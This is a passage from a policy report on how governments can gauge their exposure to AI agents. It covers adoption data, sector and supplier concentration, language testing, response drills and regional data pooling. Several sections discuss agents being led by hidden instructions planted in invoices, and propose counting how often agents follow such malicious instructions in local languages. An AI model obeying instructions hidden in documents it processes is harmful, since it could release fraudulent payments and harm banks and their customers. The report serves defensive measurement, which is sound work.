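Stein provides the regional figures most closely related to agents. In 2025, about half of the downloads of MCP servers with action tools came from the United States, about 20% from Western Europe, 5% each from China and Singapore, and 2.3% from South Korea. Stein also compares downloads of all types of tool with other measures of AI use. OpenRouter, in the table, is a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models.

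| Share of world total | US | China | Europe | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, 2023–24 | 4.8% | 20.9% | 6.7% | 67.7% |
| Claude.ai use, November 2025 | 26.0% | Not available there | 20.5% | 53.4% |
| OpenRouter tokens, May to November 2025 | 47.2% | 6.0% | 21.3% | 25.5% |
| Agent tool downloads | 49.7% | 11.0% | 18.4% | 20.8% |

The US share of tool downloads is about ten times its share of workers and nearly twice its share of Claude.ai use. Agents may therefore be more concentrated in the United States than chatbots are, but the download figures are too distorted to show by how much.

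All the location data come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), whose users are mostly Western. NPM, the other registry in the census, gives no locations, so the country split leaves out popular browser tools that people install from NPM. Only 528 of the 11,174 servers with action tools have location data, and the data end in October 2025. With so few servers, one popular tool could explain why China has 5% of action-tool downloads but 11% of all tool downloads. Stein's conclusion gives the US share as 57%, not 50%.

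PyPI also records the address of the machine that downloads a tool, and that machine may be in a different country from the user. If a Kenyan firm runs its agent on a rented computer in Virginia, the download counts as American. This probably helps explain why Singapore, with about six million people, has as many downloads as China.

Microsoft publishes figures for many more countries, though they cover generative AI in general. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The estimate draws on usage data from over a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), and Microsoft adjusts it for other devices, internet access and population. In the second quarter of 2026, diffusion was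 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 64.3% in Singapore and 49.9% in Ireland, according to Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*.

Anthropic's Economic Index calculates a usage index for each country by dividing its share of Claude.ai use by its share of the world's working-age population. In February 2026, Australia had 1.6% of use and an index of 4.1, which implies that it had about 0.4% of the working-age population. It ranked seventh, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada. An earlier edition found that 1% higher GDP per person went with a 0.7% higher index, so a country twice as rich would typically score about 60% higher.

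Microsoft's and Anthropic's rankings differ considerably. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that the UAE leads Microsoft's ranking but is not in Anthropic's top seven, while the United States is in Anthropic's top six but 21st in Microsoft's. Microsoft counts each user once, whichever of the included products they use. Anthropic counts conversations with a single product, Claude, so a country with a few heavy users can rank high.

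Neither ranking separates agents from chatbots. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft's measure omits AI built into other software, such as enterprise systems, so it would not count the use of an invoice agent inside an accounting program. The UAE plans to deliver half of its federal services using AI agents within two years, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). That would greatly increase the country's exposure, but Microsoft's figure might hardly change, because it counts people who use AI products and not services that agents run.

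Microsoft does have one measure of agent activity, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to code) associated with AI agents on GitHub, which it owns. That number rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. A breakdown by country would be useful, but only for software. For the rest of the economy, a better indicator is the share of organisations that let agents take actions, which a national survey like the one proposed earlier could measure.

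### Sectors

The same amount of use can matter much more in one sector than in another. An agent that fails at a thousand small shops disrupts mainly those shops, while one that fails at a bank handling most of a country's payments can disrupt shops across the country.

A government could track the share of transactions or decisions that agents carry out in each essential service. Sector regulators can ask firms for this figure. Regulators may be able to use tool data to decide where to start. For example, Stein found that most use of one server for making financial trades was in Cyprus. Cyprus is too small to stand out in the regional totals, but its financial regulator would have good reason to ask who was using the server and whose money they were using.

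A country can also ask what its organisations use agents for and how much they let agents do without a person's approval. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on the OECD's interviews with 25 organisations in 11 countries, including AI developers, companies, public bodies and universities. Their uses of agentic AI included software development, cybersecurity, network planning, scientific discovery and public administration. None let it operate with unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used it where tasks were structured, people could check the results, and mistakes were limited or reversible. Many required agents to wait for a person's approval at certain points.

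This is reassuring about those 25 organisations, but they can't represent 11 countries, and organisations with poor controls have less reason to give an interview. A regulator could use the findings to ask every bank or hospital it supervises which tasks its agents do, whether it can reverse a mistake, and where the checkpoints are.

### Language

Most people do not work in English, and an agent that is reliable in English may misread a contract or miss fraud in another language. Better language skills can also increase exposure, because more people then use the technology. Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Other causes may have contributed, but a government should expect use to rise when a model becomes good at the local language.

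The language gap has narrowed quickly in some cases. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored only 9 points lower. On a harder version, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other. A multilingual version of the test covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but leaves out Thai and thousands of other languages.

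These tests measure how well a model answers questions, not how well it carries out tasks as an agent. A model might answer questions in Thai well but fail to detect a hidden instruction in a Thai invoice, or its safeguards might work less well in Thai. The international network of AI institutes has therefore jointly tested agents in several languages, which also lets members share the work of translating and checking.

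A useful indicator is the gap between an agent's success rates in English and in the local language on the same tasks. The government needs native speakers to write the test, because a literal translation may not resemble real local documents, such as invoices. It should also compare safety by counting how often the agent follows malicious instructions in each language.

### Suppliers

Even if a country has many suppliers of agents, most of them may depend on the same few models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A fault in one of those model families could affect products from competing companies.

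Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. In an invented market with ten products that each have a 10% share, the index is 0.10. If six of the products run on one model family, three on another and one on a third, the index by model is:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

Two equal suppliers would give 0.50, so in terms of models this market is almost as concentrated as one with only two suppliers.

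The finding about three model families describes prominent products at the end of 2025, not what any particular country uses. It may be a poor guide to China, where ChatGPT and Claude.ai are not available, or to countries that buy much of their software from Chinese companies. A government should ask essential services which model each of their agents runs on and how long it would take to switch to another. For ministries, it can get the same information from public procurement contracts. Stein notes that some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations depend on a few language models.

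A second model protects against only some failures. If both models follow the same hidden instruction, switching between them will not stop the fraud. Someone would have to do the work by hand, which requires staff who still know how.

### Capacity to respond

The OECD's AI website describes the OECD.AI Index as an assessment of countries' progress in implementing the OECD Recommendation on AI, which sets out principles for AI in general. A high score is therefore evidence that a country has adopted AI policies, but not that its officials could stop a faulty agent outside office hours.

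A drill would directly test how quickly an organisation can respond when an agent fails. The government could tell a bank that its payment agent has begun to pay fraudsters, then time how long the bank takes to stop the agent, find the affected payments and resume making payments by hand. The indicator is the number of hours each step takes. Drills also reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss, such as an emergency number that nobody answers.

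Staff who work with agents also need to recognise when something is wrong. Goron reports that, in a Microsoft survey, 63% of Irish workers used AI tools at work in 2026, but only 40% said they had received enough training or guidance. The figures cover all AI, not just agents, but they suggest that a country near the top of an adoption ranking may not be well prepared.

### Small samples and missing signals

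International data are weakest for small and poor countries. When Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values as a result. If an official sees that her country is level with its neighbour, both figures may be the regional average.

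Anthropic's sample contains one million conversations, but very few come from a small country. Suppose a country has 0.02% of the world's working-age population and uses Claude at a fifth of the rate its population would predict. It would have about 40 conversations in the sample. If four of them concerned finance, the estimated share would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 23%. If none did, the true share could still be as high as about 7.5%. VPNs, which make users appear to be in another country, could also distort a sample this small.

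Incident records can also mislead a country where few places use agents. If a serious failure happens once a year in every thousand places that use an agent, a country with 300 such places has a 74% chance of seeing none in a given year. A clean record would therefore not show that its agents are safer than anyone else's.

An empty cell in a table can mean that agents are rare, that nobody looked, or that their use was counted in another country's total. Before treating an empty cell as good news, a government should check whether the source would have picked up local use. Microsoft's data has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China. ETN reports that the next edition will include more AI services, which Microsoft expects to raise China's figure in particular; some of that increase will come from better counting.

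### A small country without a testing institute

Suppose a country has two million people, its own language, two large banks and no institute that can test AI. It needs to find out how its firms use AI models, but it does not need to repeat AISI's cyber tests or METR's time-horizon measurements, because those firms use the same models as everyone else.

| Factor | Indicator | Take from others | Collect at home |
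|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of organisations that let agents take actions | Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures, as rough background | A survey of 400 firms, and questions to every ministry |
| Sectors | Share of each essential service that agents carry out | Counts of tools by sector | Figures from both banks, the power company and the hospitals |
| Language | Success rate of hidden instructions in the local language | Test designs and English results | 200 test invoices written by native speakers |
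| Suppliers | Share of essential agent use that depends on one model family | The AI Agent Index | The model behind each agent, from contracts |
| Capacity | Hours needed to stop an agent and restore the service | Accounts of incidents elsewhere | A yearly drill |

Some of this is easier for a small country or region. The government can question every bank instead of a sample, and a handful of officials could probably do it in a few weeks. If about 10% of firms use agents, a survey of 400 firms would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is good enough for a first estimate. A local university could run the language test on ordinary commercial versions of the agents.

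Suppose the survey finds that only 6% of firms let agents take actions, but one of them is a bank that handles 60% of the country's payments. The bank uses an agent to release payments that its fraud filter has held. The tax office's agent comes from a different company but runs on the same model. In the language test, 20 of the 200 hidden instructions succeed. This 10% success rate, with an interval from about 7% to 15%, is above the 5% threshold in the previous section's illustrative scheme. In the drill, the bank takes 30 hours to stop its agent because only the foreign supplier can switch it off.

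The country is highly exposed even though it makes little use of AI agents. It could require the bank to have its own off switch and to have a person approve large payments, neither of which needs an AI institute. It could also send the successful instructions to the model's developer, though a small country may wait a long time for a reply.

### What a region can pool

A regional body can collect enough cases to notice rare failures. If ten countries each have 300 places that use an agent, and the failure rate is again one in a thousand per year, together they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in a year, compared with 26% for one country alone. Pooling works only if the countries report the same kinds of event and share those reports promptly.

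Regional data can also improve a small national survey. A standard method combines the two:

estimate = w × national result + (1 − w) × regional average, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of responses, and k is the variance of answers within a country divided by the variance between countries. Suppose 10% of 40 firms in one country use agents, the regional average is 20%, and countries typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points. Then k is 0.16 / 0.01 = 16, w is 0.71, and the estimate is about 13%. Microsoft assigns the regional average to countries with no data of their own, which is equivalent to setting w to zero.

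A regional average is less useful when the countries in the region differ more. In the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Microsoft's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 64.3% in Singapore but 13.4% in Thailand, according to a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. If countries differed from the regional average by 25 points, k would be about 2.6, and the 40 local responses would get 94% of the weight. ASEAN could gain more from sharing test designs and testers, with each member supplying its own language, than from using a regional average.

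The African Union would first need more data to pool. It could agree on a few survey questions and help members that can't afford to ask them. A Swahili test would serve several East African countries, and a joint request to Microsoft or Anthropic for better country figures would have more influence than separate ones. National figures would still matter, because a country can differ greatly from a wider average. IT-Online reports that 23.1% of working-age South Africans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, well above the 15.4% that Microsoft gives for the Global South.

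The EU has the most resources to pool, since it already has harmonised surveys and can legally require developers to provide information that a small member state might struggle to get on its own. It could give each member the findings that concern it, along with shared tests in all the official languages.

A regional list of which banks depend on which models would help an attacker choose targets, and some governments may not trust their neighbours with it. Member countries could withhold the banks' names and report only totals, such as the percentage of payments that depends on each model family. In a country with two banks, even a total can reveal which bank it describes, so the regional body would have to combine figures from such countries before publishing them.
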